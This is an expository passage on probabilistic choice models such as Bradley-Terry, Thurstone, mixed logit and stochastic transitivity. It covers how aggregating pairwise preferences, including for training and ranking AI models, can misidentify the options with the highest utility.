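The Mallows model is a version of the rank-only user, so it is not responsive. Goyal and Sarmasarkar left it out of their study of voting because it does not account for how close each candidate is to the voter. It also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The user is nine times as likely to pick A as C when B is available, but only three times as likely when they rank A and C alone by the same procedure.

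### Pooled users

Suppose every user follows the Bradley-Terry model, but 60 percent of them prefer A by 2 in utility and the other 40 percent prefer B by 10. The first group chooses A 88.1 percent of the time, and the second almost never does. Across the population, A's share is 0.6 × 0.881, or about 53 percent. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8.

Every user here is reasonable, but their choices don't all come from the same set of utilities. An observer who fits a single Bradley-Terry model to the pooled data will conclude that A is better by 0.11.

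The error arises because the link function flattens. Someone who prefers B by 10 has five times as much at stake as someone who prefers it by 2, but is only slightly more likely to choose it, since no probability can exceed 1. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the utility gap, vote shares would track average utility exactly. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so noisier users can produce a better collective answer. If all the utilities in the example are divided by ten and the noise stays the same, A's share falls to 44 percent and the majority favors B, which has the higher average.

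Averages like these require assuming that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone, which choices alone cannot establish. Without that assumption, it makes no sense to say that the population chose the worse option.

Economists call a population of logit users with varying utilities a *mixed logit* model. Such a model can also produce Debreu's bus pattern. Suppose half of commuters value the car 5 more than any bus, and the other half value any bus 5 more than the car. With one bus, the car's share is 50 percent. With two identical buses, the car's share is still 49.5 percent, and each bus gets 25.2 percent. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds for each commuter but not for the population. The population also violates order preservation, because the car has a larger share than each bus even though their average utilities are equal.

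### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this problem can get. They consider a large population of Bradley-Terry users whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1. A voting rule picks an option based on the users' comparisons. The rule's *distortion* is the highest average utility of any option divided by the average utility of the option the rule picks, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that the option picked can have only a quarter of the highest average utility.

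If each user makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

where β is the rationality parameter, which is higher when users choose more carefully. At a β of 5 this is about 2.5, and at 10 it is about 5. As β approaches 0, it approaches 1. With unlimited data, in other words, the unavoidable loss disappears when users are very noisy and grows as they become more accurate, just as in the example with A and B.

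The proof works because different populations can produce identical data. The divided population above chooses A over B 53 percent of the time, and so would a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.11. But B has the higher average utility in the first population, while A has the higher average in the second. A rule based on one comparison per person can't distinguish between these populations, however many people take part.

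Rules differ in how close they come to this limit:

- *Maximal Lotteries* picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that the resulting lottery at least breaks even against every other option in head-to-head margins. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the limit exactly.
- *Borda* picks the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons, and *Copeland* picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majorities. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves that, for users who submit Plackett-Luce rankings, neither can exceed twice the limit, however many options there are.
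- *Plurality* picks the option with the most first places. Its distortion can reach roughly half the number of options or half of e^β, whichever is smaller.
- *Random dictator* picks one voter's favorite, and its distortion grows in proportion to the number of options.

Borda and Copeland do much better when voters' rankings contain random mistakes. When voters rank candidates exactly by utility, the distortion of both rules has no upper limit, because the rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. Random mistakes give some indication of this, since people make fewer of them when more is at stake.

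Gölz and colleagues applied this to training AI models. The usual method fits one Bradley-Terry model to many people's comparisons and then trains the AI to score well on it. With no other constraint, this is equivalent to Borda. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the one they started from. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the pairs that people compare are drawn in a correlated way. A training method based on Maximal Lotteries keeps its distortion of about β/2 even with this constraint. These distortions are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much average utility is lost in practice.

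If each user made many comparisons, an observer could get around this limit by estimating each person's utilities and then averaging them. Few datasets allow this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a release of Chatbot Arena data with 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average. Strong preferences also take many repetitions to measure. Someone who prefers B by 10 picks A about once in 22,000 choices, so a few answers would show that they prefer B but not by how much.

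Response times also provide information, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model of how people decide, using response times along with choices brings the distortion down to 1 as the data grow.

### Noise without restrictions

Each of the noise models above has a particular flaw. A random utility model with no restrictions on the noise can produce any behavior.

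Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved this for games. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds noisily to the expected payoffs of their actions, which depend on how often the other players take each of theirs. In any finite game, any behavior in which every action has some chance of being played is such an equilibrium for a suitable choice of noise. Even if the noise must have mean zero for every action, dropping either half of the usual assumption of independent and identically distributed noise is enough for this result.

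Once the other players' behavior is fixed, each player simply faces a menu of actions with known payoffs, so an example with one user is enough to see why. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and we want the user to choose B 90 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues describe both constructions:

1. *Independent but not identical.* Give A no noise. Let B's noise be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. B's total is 3 nine times in ten, and the user takes it.
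2. *Identical but not independent.* Let A's noise be equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. B's noise is always A's noise plus 2, except that a value above 10 wraps around to the bottom of the range, like the hand of a clock. B's noise is then also spread evenly between −10 and 10, but it exceeds A's by 2 nine times in ten.

Neither construction would work with independent normal noise, because the better of any two options would then be chosen more often. The first relies on skewed noise that usually makes B look slightly better than it is and occasionally makes it look much worse, and the second relies on an unusual kind of dependence in the noise.

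Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit to behavior in a single game is no evidence for quantal response equilibrium unless the researcher has restricted the noise in advance. They don't conclude that the theory is wrong. One restriction the researcher can impose is interchangeable noise, which implies order preservation, a property an experimenter can check directly. Another is that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change, which leads to predictions about how behavior should differ between games.

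Models of limited attention have the same problem. Manzini and Mariotti proved that if attention to each option can vary freely from menu to menu, their model fits any choice rule in which every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, under every possible ranking of the options. We therefore can't infer from the choices which option is best.

The table compares the main models in this section with some from earlier sections. "Can fail" means that the condition fails for some utilities and parameters. For the pooled users, order preservation refers to average utility.

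| Model | Order preservation in menus of two | Order preservation in larger menus | Responsive | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit, Plackett-Luce | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent normal noise, equal variances | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Independent normal noise, unequal variances | yes | can fail | yes | no |
| Correlated probit | yes | can fail | yes | no |
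| Nested logit | yes | can fail between nests | yes | only within a nest |
| Default-weighted logit | can fail | can fail | yes | yes |
| Random consideration sets | can fail | can fail | no | no |
| Mallows | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pooled logit users (mixed logit) | can fail | can fail | yes, if no user's utility for the option falls | no |

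## How much weaker the assumption is than a fixed formula

For two options, order preservation fixes only which one the user picks more often, whereas Bradley-Terry fixes exactly how often. Three well-studied conditions lie between these extremes. The five conditions, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. **Order preservation:** p(i over j) is above 1/2 exactly when u(i) is greater than u(j).
2. **Moderate utility:** p(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)), where F is some link function and d(i, j) measures how different the two options are.
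3. **Simple scalability:** p(i over j) = F(u(i), u(j)), for some function F that rises with i's utility and falls with j's.
4. **Unknown link:** p(i over j) = F(u(i) − u(j)), for some link function F.
5. **Known link:** the same formula with a particular F, such as the logistic curve of Bradley-Terry.

A user who satisfies one of these conditions also satisfies all the weaker ones. The first three correspond to weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, which an observer can check from choice probabilities alone. The table shows how often the user must pick A over C under each condition, given how often they pick A over B and B over C.

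| Condition | A over B 60%, B over C 60% | A over B 60%, B over C 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Order preservation | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 60 | more than 60 |
| Strong transitivity | at least 60 | at least 80 |
| Unknown link | more than 60 | more than 80 |
| Thurstone-Mosteller | 69.4 | 86.3 |
| Bradley-Terry | 69.2 | 85.7 |

Choices can show that some set of utilities fits a condition, but not that these are the user's true utilities. For example, the default-weighted user's choices fit even Bradley-Terry, but with utilities that wrongly rank B above A.

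### Order preservation and weak transitivity

Some set of utilities makes a user reasonable in every menu of two exactly when the user's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

If a reasonable user picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), so the user also picks A over C at least half the time.

Conversely, if weak transitivity holds, we can sort any finite set of options so that the user picks each one at least half the time over every option below it. Two options share a position if the user picks each half the time when choosing between them. Numbering the positions from the bottom up gives utilities that fit the user's choices.

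Ties need no separate rule because weak transitivity already covers them. Suppose the user picks A over B more than half the time and B over C exactly half the time. If they also picked C over A at least half the time, weak transitivity would require them to pick B over A at least half the time, but they pick B less often than that. So they must pick A over C more than half the time.

Weak transitivity restricts only which option in each pair is chosen more often. It allows a user to pick A over B 95 percent of the time, B over C 95 percent of the time, and A over C only 51 percent of the time. He and Natenzon consider this too permissive and argue for a condition that, in this example, requires the user to pick A over C at least 95 percent of the time.

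### Moderate utility

Some pairs of options are harder to compare than others. He and Natenzon retell an example by the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, but still hesitates between it and the pony. Under strong transitivity, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

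The *moderate utility model*, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, accounts for this by dividing the utility gap by a distance d. The two bicycles are close together, so even a small difference in utility leads to consistent choices between them. The pony is far from both, so the probabilities for choices between it and either bicycle are closer to one half. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, so going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B.

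*Moderate transitivity* applies when a user picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. It requires the probability of picking A over C to be greater than the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. To see that the model implies this, let s(i, j) = (u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j), and let m be the smaller of s(A, B) and s(B, C), neither of which is negative.

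1. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so u(A) − u(C) = s(A, B)·d(A, B) + s(B, C)·d(B, C) ≥ m·(d(A, B) + d(B, C)).
2. By the triangle inequality, the last expression is at least m·d(A, C).
3. Dividing by d(A, C) gives s(A, C) ≥ m. Since F is increasing, p(A over C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

If s(A, B) and s(B, C) differ, the inequality in step 1 is strict, so p(A over C) is strictly above the smaller one.

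He and Natenzon proved the converse, that any moderately transitive choices among finitely many options fit the model for some utilities, distances and link. They also showed that without the triangle inequality, the model fits exactly the weakly transitive choices, so the inequality accounts for the whole difference between weak and moderate transitivity.

Correlated probit and nested logit both belong to this class. In correlated probit, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between two noise terms. So the user with unequal noise in the previous section satisfies moderate transitivity, despite violating strong transitivity. They picked A over C 74 percent of the time, which is above 63 percent, the smaller of the other two figures.

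Not every random utility model is moderately transitive. He and Natenzon give an example in which the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely. The user then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, which violates even weak transitivity.

### Simple scalability and strong transitivity

Under simple scalability, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their utilities, and raising an option's utility always makes it more likely to be chosen. For menus of two, simple scalability therefore amounts to a label-free and responsive choice rule.

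Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that simple scalability is equivalent to a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a user picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, the probability that they pick A over C must be at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities, and strictly higher if both are above one half.

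One direction is short. Since F(x, x) = 1/2, the user picks A over B at least half the time only if u(A) ≥ u(B), and likewise for B and C. Replacing B by A as the first option, or B by C as the second, can then only raise the probability:

- p(A over C) = F(u(A), u(C)) ≥ F(u(B), u(C)) = p(B over C)
- p(A over C) = F(u(A), u(C)) ≥ F(u(A), u(B)) = p(A over B)

If the utilities differ, both inequalities are strict.

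For the other direction, suppose strong transitivity holds in its strict form and the user picks i over j more than half the time. Then i also does better than j against any third option k:

- If the user picks j over k at least half the time, strong transitivity puts p(i over k) above p(j over k).
- If k lies between them, the user picks i over k at least half the time and j over k less than half the time.
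- If the user picks k over i more than half the time, strong transitivity puts p(k over j) above p(k over i), so i again does better against k.

By the same reasoning, options that the user picks equally often do equally well against every rival. We can therefore set an option's utility to its average probability of winning, which Shah and Wainwright (2015) call its score in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. F then works like a lookup table that gives the choice probability for each pair of scores, and the three cases guarantee that the probability of choosing an option rises with its own score and falls with its rival's.

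Simple scalability implies moderate transitivity because the larger of two probabilities is never below the smaller one.

### Ties and the 90 percent user

Most researchers define strong transitivity with "at least" throughout, as the table does. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, shows that this weaker form allows F to have flat stretches, as long as the user picks the better of any two options more than half the time.

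Suppose a user picks the better option 90 percent of the time in every pair, however large the gap in utility. This is the constant-error user with an error rate of 10 percent. All three choice probabilities are equal, so the choices satisfy moderate transitivity and the "at least" form of strong transitivity. But they fail the strict form, because the user picks A over C no more often than A over B.

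No Bradley-Terry model fits this user, who chooses the better option 90 percent of the time in every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or 98.8 percent. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best-fitting model predicts about 84 percent for A over B, 84 percent for B over C and 96 percent for A over C. No other strictly increasing function of the utility gap fits either, because the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B, so p(A over C) would have to be above 90 percent.

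A link with flat stretches does fit the 90 percent user. It gives a choice probability of 10 percent for every negative gap, 50 percent at zero and 90 percent for every positive gap. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) allows links like this one, so this user follows a link under that paper's definition but not under the one used here.

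### Utility differences with an unknown link

A link model is simply scalable because F(u(i) − u(j)) rises with u(i) and falls with u(j). With three options, every simply scalable model is also a link model. Suppose the user picks A over B and B over C more than half the time, and picks A over C more often than either. Then we can choose utility gaps in the same order as the probabilities and draw an increasing curve F through the points.

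With four options, this can fail. Suppose a user has these probabilities, in percent, of picking the row option over the column option:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| B | | 75 | 80 |
| C | | | 70 |

The figures rise from left to right and fall from top to bottom, and every set of three options satisfies strong transitivity in its strict form. For instance, the user picks A over B 60 percent of the time, B over D 80 percent, and A over D 90 percent. The choices therefore satisfy simple scalability.

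But no link on utility differences can produce them. If one did, a higher probability would mean a larger gap. The user picks C over D more often than A over B, and A over C more often than B over D, so

u(C) − u(D) > u(A) − u(B), and
u(A) − u(C) > u(B) − u(D).

Adding the two lines gives u(A) − u(D) > u(A) − u(D), which is impossible. This holds for every link, including those with flat stretches.

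Under the general rule, called the *quadruple condition*, a user who picks a over b at least as often as c over d must also pick a over c at least as often as b over d. Here the user picks C over D at least as often as A over B, so they would have to pick C over A at least as often as D over B. They violate the condition because they pick C over A 15 percent of the time and D over B 20 percent of the time.

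Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, report that Debreu proved this condition guarantees a link model if the set of options is rich enough that any probability between two attainable ones is also attainable, and the probabilities vary continuously. With a finite set of options, the quadruple condition is necessary but not always sufficient. A link model then requires that no list of gap comparisons, however long, adds up to a contradiction like the one above.

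Choices like these are plausible if options differ in more than one respect. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, and whose comfort declines in the same order. If one car is more efficient by at least 10 kilometers per liter, the buyer always takes it. Otherwise, the buyer chooses by comfort, with some noise. The buyer takes car 1 over car 2 in 75 percent of cases, and car 3 over car 4 in 62.5 percent. In any link model, the buyer would then have to take car 1 over car 3 at least as often as car 2 over car 4. But the buyer takes car 1 over car 3 only 87.5 percent of the time, because they choose between those two by comfort, and always takes car 2 over car 4, because it is 12 kilometers per liter more efficient.

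Violations like these can be hard to detect. In the four-option table, changing A over C from 85 to 82 percent and B over D from 80 to 83 percent would let a link model fit, with gaps of 1, 2 and 1.5 between neighboring options. To distinguish 80 from 85 percent at 95 percent confidence, an observer needs roughly 440 choices from each pair.

### Fixing the link

Suppose a user picks A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent, and A over C 65 percent. A model with an unknown link function F can fit these rates, since F can be 0.60 at a utility gap of 1 and 0.65 at a gap of 2. But given the first two rates, Bradley-Terry requires the user to pick A over C 69.2 percent of the time, and Thurstone-Mosteller requires 69.4 percent.

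As we saw earlier, Bradley-Terry makes the two possible cycles among any three options equally likely. He and Natenzon explain that Luce turned this into an exact test, which applies when no probability is 0 or 1:

p(A over B) · p(B over C) · p(C over A) = p(B over A) · p(C over B) · p(A over C).

In this example, the left side is 0.126 and the right side is 0.104. If the two sides are equal for every set of three options, we can set u(C) to 0 and define the utility of every other option as the logarithm of its odds against C. The odds of A over B then equal A's odds against C divided by B's odds against C, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

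In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) developed a test for any given link. If every pair of n options is compared k times, the smallest departure from the link that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of comparisons per pair therefore halves the smallest detectable departure.

### Counting what each condition rules out

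With ten options, any known link from utility gaps to choice probabilities, such as Bradley-Terry's, determines all 45 pair probabilities from nine free numbers. The weaker conditions impose only inequalities, so they leave 45 free numbers. This holds even if we assume there is a link but don't know its shape. If no two gaps are equal, the link can pass through any 45 probabilities that are in the same order as the gaps.

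He and Natenzon compare the weaker conditions by ranking the options from best to worst and counting the possible orders of the pair probabilities, leaving out ties. Weak transitivity allows every order. With three options ranked A, B, C, moderate transitivity rules out the two orders in which the probability of choosing A over C is the lowest of the three. The table extends their method to the stronger conditions.

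| Condition | Orders with three options | Orders with four options | Free numbers with ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order preservation | 6 | 720 | 45 |
| Moderate transitivity | 4 | 176 | 45 |
| Simple scalability | 2 | 16 | 45 |
| Unknown link | 2 | 10 | 45 |
| Known link | 2 | 10 | 9 |

With four options, simple scalability rules out 98 percent of the orders that a reasonable user's choices could have. Requiring a link on utility differences removes only six more orders. Fixing the link removes none, although it determines the probabilities. The differences grow with more options. With five, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders, and He and Natenzon proved that this share approaches zero as the number of options grows. The orders are not equally likely in practice, so these counts measure how much a condition rules out in principle, not how often it fails.

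### How far strongly transitive choices can be from any formula

Shah and colleagues proved that some strongly transitive choice probabilities are not even close to those of any link model. They arrange the probabilities for all pairs of n options in an n × n matrix and measure the distance between two matrices by the average squared difference between their entries. For every n ≥ 4, there are strongly transitive matrices that are at least a fixed positive distance from every link model, whatever its link and utilities. This minimum distance does not shrink as n grows.

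The proof divides the options into four equal groups, where options from different groups have the same choice probabilities as the corresponding cars. Any four options, one from each group, therefore break the rule that every link model must satisfy. So a link model must get the probability wrong for cars 1 and 2 or cars 3 and 4 in the first comparison, or for one of the pairs in the second. Averaging over all such sets of four gives a root-mean-square error of at least 1/32, or about 3 percentage points, even for the best link model.

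Shah and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model to several kinds of simulated data. It did well on data from Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, as expected, since the two curves are similar. But on data from the 90 percent user and other strongly transitive matrices, its error stopped falling as the number of options grew.

### Estimating the probabilities without a formula

With 100 options, a strongly transitive matrix has 4,950 free numbers, compared with 99 for Bradley-Terry. Shah and colleagues proved that estimating the matrix nevertheless takes surprisingly little more data. If an observer sees one choice from each pair of n options, the best possible average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a standard known link, and is at most of order (log n)²/n under strong transitivity alone. If the observer sees only a random fraction of the pairs, both errors grow in inverse proportion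 to that fraction.

There are two reasons why the extra freedom costs so little:

- **Neighboring entries constrain each other.** Once the options are in the right order, the probabilities rise along each row and fall down each column. The observer can average over similar pairs to reduce the noise, much as one can draw a smooth surface through scattered measurements.
- **The order itself contains little information.** A hundred options have about 10^158 possible orders, but identifying one of them takes only about 525 yes-or-no answers, and the observer has 4,950 choices to work with.

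However, "nearly the same rate" applies only when n is large. With 100 options, (log n)² is about 21, so the guarantee allows a substantial loss in a small dataset.

The larger drawback of the weaker assumption is that it makes computation harder. Fitting Bradley-Terry is an optimization problem with no false peaks, so a computer can solve it quickly. Under strong transitivity, the best-fitting matrix could have any of the n! possible orders, and Shah and colleagues suspected that no algorithm can find it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Several faster methods give up some accuracy. The table ignores constants and logarithms, so it compares only how quickly the errors shrink.

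| Method | Average squared error | Value at 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weak patterns from the data matrix (Shah and colleagues) | n^(−1/2) | 1/100 |
| Two-dimensional sorting (2018) | n^(−3/4) | 1/1,000 |
| Iterative soft ranking (2023) | n^(−5/6) | about 1/2,150 |
| Best possible, with unlimited computation | n^(−1) | 1/10,000 |

The sorting method from *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) was the first fast method to improve on the n^(−1/2) rate for every strongly transitive matrix. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) developed iterative soft ranking. This method repeatedly updates a measure of confidence that one option ranks above another, using the two options' results against the rivals that best tell them apart. The paper left open whether any fast method can reach the best possible rate under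 strong transitivity.

Shah and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that nearly reaches this rate if every pair's choice probability is at least a fixed margin away from 50 percent. It first finds the order that disagrees with the fewest choices, then fits the probabilities to that order. But the number of steps grows with such a high power of n that they couldn't run it on a matrix of any reasonable size.

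### Below strong transitivity

Shah and colleagues proved that one choice per pair is no longer enough to estimate the matrix when strong transitivity is relaxed to moderate or weak transitivity. However many options there are, the worst-case average squared error stays above a fixed amount, as it would with no assumption at all.

With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, and under weak transitivity the probability that the user picks the better option in each pair can be anything above 50 percent, whatever the other probabilities are. So even an observer who knows the true order learns nothing from a choice between A and B about how consistently the user picks A over C.

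Moderate transitivity does connect the probabilities, but the connections can be empty. Number the options from best to worst, and suppose the user chooses at random from every pair except those in which the better option has an odd number and the worse one an even number. Take any such pair, say options 1 and 4, and any option between them. If that option is odd, like 3, the user chooses at random between it and option 1. If it is even, like 2, the user chooses at random between it and option 4. Either way, moderate transitivity requires only that the user pick option 1 over option 4 at least half the time. With 100 options, 1,275 probabilities can vary freely between 50 and 100 percent in this way. (This uses the version of moderate transitivity with "at least", which He and Natenzon note is indistinguishable from theirs in finite data.)

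An observer who assumes only that the user is reasonable must therefore measure each pair of options separately to learn the choice probabilities. Estimating one probability near 50 percent with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 choices. 100 options form 4,950 pairs, so measuring them all this way would take 495,000 choices.

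## What can be learned about utility from a reasonable user's choices

An observer who wants to know what is good for a user needs to know the user's utilities, which can be inferred from choice probabilities. How much the observer can learn about utility this way depends on which of the conditions in the previous section they assume.

### What each assumption identifies

Suppose a user picks A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 75 percent and A over C 82 percent. To the nearest percentage point, these rates fit every condition from order preservation to Bradley-Terry, so the observer can't tell from them which condition to assume. To compare what each condition implies about utility, we can set C's utility to 0 and A's to 1 and ask where B lies between them.

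| Assumption | B's utility, if C is 0 and A is 1 |
|---|---|
| Order preservation | anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Simple scalability | anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Unknown link | anywhere between 0.5 and 1 |
| Thurstone-Mosteller | 0.727 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.730 |

Under **order preservation**, an observer can learn only the ranking of the options by utility. Choices from one large menu are enough, without any pairwise choices. If the user picks A, B and C from the full menu on 60, 30 and 10 days out of a hundred, then A has the highest utility of the three and C the lowest. Simple scalability restricts the probabilities much more, but the observer still learns only the ranking, because the function F can change to undo any increasing rescaling of the utilities.

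**An unknown link** on utility differences also lets us rank the gaps between options. The user picks B over C more often than A over B, so the gap between B and C is larger, and B must lie in the upper half of the range from C to A. More options narrow this range further. If the user picks A over some option M exactly as often as M over C, then M is halfway between A and C, at 0.5. A second option halfway between M and A is at 0.75, and the user's choices between it and B show whether B is above or below it. Each further midpoint halves the remaining range. If the options include all these midpoints, as sums of money might, the choices determine every utility except for the scale and the origin.

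*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) trains language models without assuming the form of the link, the function that turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The true reward of a response is then its score times an unknown constant, plus a shift that can vary from prompt to prompt.

**A known link** lets us convert each observed share directly into a utility gap. Gaps add up, so nine well-chosen pairs are enough to place ten options. The comparisons must be *connected*, meaning a chain of compared pairs joins any two options. If the user has only compared soups with soups and desserts with desserts, we can't calculate whether the best soup is better than the best dessert.

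Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that even when the data are connected, a best-fitting set of finite utilities exists only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. An option that has never lost breaks this condition, because raising its utility always improves the fit. They also show that when an option has met only one rival, and each has won at least once, the fitted gap between their utilities exactly reproduces the observed share of wins.

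### Finding the ranking

The simplest way to rank two options is to offer the user the same choice repeatedly and see which option they pick more often. If the user picks the better option 90 percent of the time, three choices are enough for at least a 95 percent chance that the majority is correct. At 60 percent, it takes about 65 choices, and at 55 percent about 270.

A reasonable user's preferences contain no cycles, so the observer can skip many pairs. One method adds the options to a ranked list one at a time, comparing each new option with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ten options require at most 25 pairs this way instead of 45, although each majority has to be more than 95 percent reliable for all 25 to be right.

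An observer can instead pool information across rivals by counting wins. Each option is compared with randomly chosen others, and the observer ranks the options by the share of comparisons they win. Shah and Wainwright analyze this method without assuming anything about the choice probabilities. They point out that the order it estimates is the true order in every strongly transitive model, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller. This is because, under strong transitivity, the better of two options does at least as well against any third option.

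*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies a version in which the observer uses the wins so far to decide which options to compare next. Its method needs at most a logarithmic factor more comparisons than the minimum. Knowing that Bradley-Terry or Thurstone-Mosteller was correct could reduce the number of comparisons by no more than a logarithmic factor, as long as no choice probability is close to 0 or 1.

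For a user who is merely reasonable, however, counting wins can give the wrong order. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats B three times out of five, A beats C three times out of five, and B beats C ten times out of eleven. If these shares are the user's true probabilities, a reasonable user must rank A first, then B, then C. But A wins 60 percent of the time against each rival, while B wins 40 percent against A and 91 percent against C, an average of 65 percent. B therefore comes first both on wins and under Bradley-Terry, which puts it 0.32 above A. Bradley-Terry can't represent a user who finds B and C easy to compare but A and C hard, so it reverses the weak preference for A over B to fit the strong preference for B over C.

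To see how common such reversals are, Noothigattu and colleagues drew three-option datasets at random from all those whose majorities agree with a ranking. Bradley-Terry contradicted the majorities in 16.6 percent of them, and Thurstone-Mosteller in 17.8 percent. Because the datasets were randomly drawn rather than collected from users, these figures don't show how often real users cause the problem.

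If every pair has the same number of comparisons, strong transitivity rules out reversals under Bradley-Terry. The best-fitting utilities make each option's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, and expected wins rise with utility, so Bradley-Terry ranks the options by their number of wins.

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank AI models by scores defined directly from the choice probabilities, such as a model's average share of wins against the others, instead of using the counts to fit a Bradley-Terry model. Their confidence intervals do not rely on the logistic curve. The scores are well defined for any users, but whether they rank models by utility still depends on a condition like strong transitivity.

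### How a wrong formula can reverse the order

Bradley-Terry can also go wrong for a strongly transitive user if some pairs are missing from the data. Suppose the true order of four options is A, B, C, D, and the observer has seen a very large number of choices, but only from three pairs. The user picks A over C 60 percent of the time, C over D 60 percent, and B over D 90 percent.

The three pairs form a chain from A through C and D to B, so Bradley-Terry fits all three shares exactly:

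- u(A) − u(C) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41
- u(C) − u(D) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41
- u(B) − u(D) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

A is therefore 0.81 logits (units of utility on the logistic scale) above D, and B is 2.20 above D, so B is 1.39 above A. The model predicts that the user will pick B over A 80 percent of the time, but the user actually picks A over B 55 percent of the time. The observer can't detect this error from the data, because the model fits them perfectly. The Thurstone-Mosteller model also wrongly predicts that the user will usually pick B, with a probability of 78 percent.

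This user's behavior is not especially strange. The following probabilities, in percent, of picking the row option over the column option are consistent with everything above:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| B | | 55 | 90 |
| C | | | 60 |

The figures rise from left to right and fall from top to bottom, and they satisfy the strict form of strong transitivity. They also fit a link on utility differences. If A, B, C and D are worth 4, 3, 2 and 0, the user picks the better option 55 percent of the time at a gap of 1, 60 percent at 2, 90 percent at 3 and 95 percent at 4. The user chooses almost at random when the gap is small and rarely errs when it is large. Bradley-Terry's only error is the shape of the curve, but this is enough to reverse the order of A and B, the two best options.

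An observer who assumes only order preservation avoids the mistake. The three observed pairs show that A is better than C, C is better than D, and B is better than D. B could still be first, second or third. Strong transitivity rules out third place, because if C were better than B, the user would pick C over D at least as often as B over D, which is not what happened. But neither strong transitivity nor an unknown link settles whether A is better than B. The observer has to collect more choices, most simply between A and B.

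If the user instead chose equally often from all six pairs, the same formula would put A above B by about 0.2. So the fitted order depends on which pairs the observer collected. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that, with unlimited data, fitting Bradley-Terry minimizes the average mismatch (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the true and fitted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if the formula is correct, because it can then fit every pair perfectly. If the formula is wrong, the answer partly reflects the choice of pairs, and more data of the same kind only makes the observer more confident in it.

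According to Pukdee and colleagues, the preferences in a dataset fit Bradley-Terry if and only if they could have come from a process that draws each winner from one distribution and each loser, independently, from another. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. A developer can ensure that Bradley-Terry fits by generating "good" and "bad" responses with two separate programs, but the scores then describe the difference between the programs, which need not match what any user values.

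### Learning the order without the formula

The observer can learn the ranking without a formula, by finding the one that matches as many of the user's choices as possible. If the user picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time, a ranking that puts that option first matches 60 percent of those choices, and one that puts it second matches 40 percent. The true ranking therefore has the highest expected number of matches on every pair, so with enough data it matches the most choices overall. The pairs in the data must still be enough to determine the ranking, which they weren't for A and B above.

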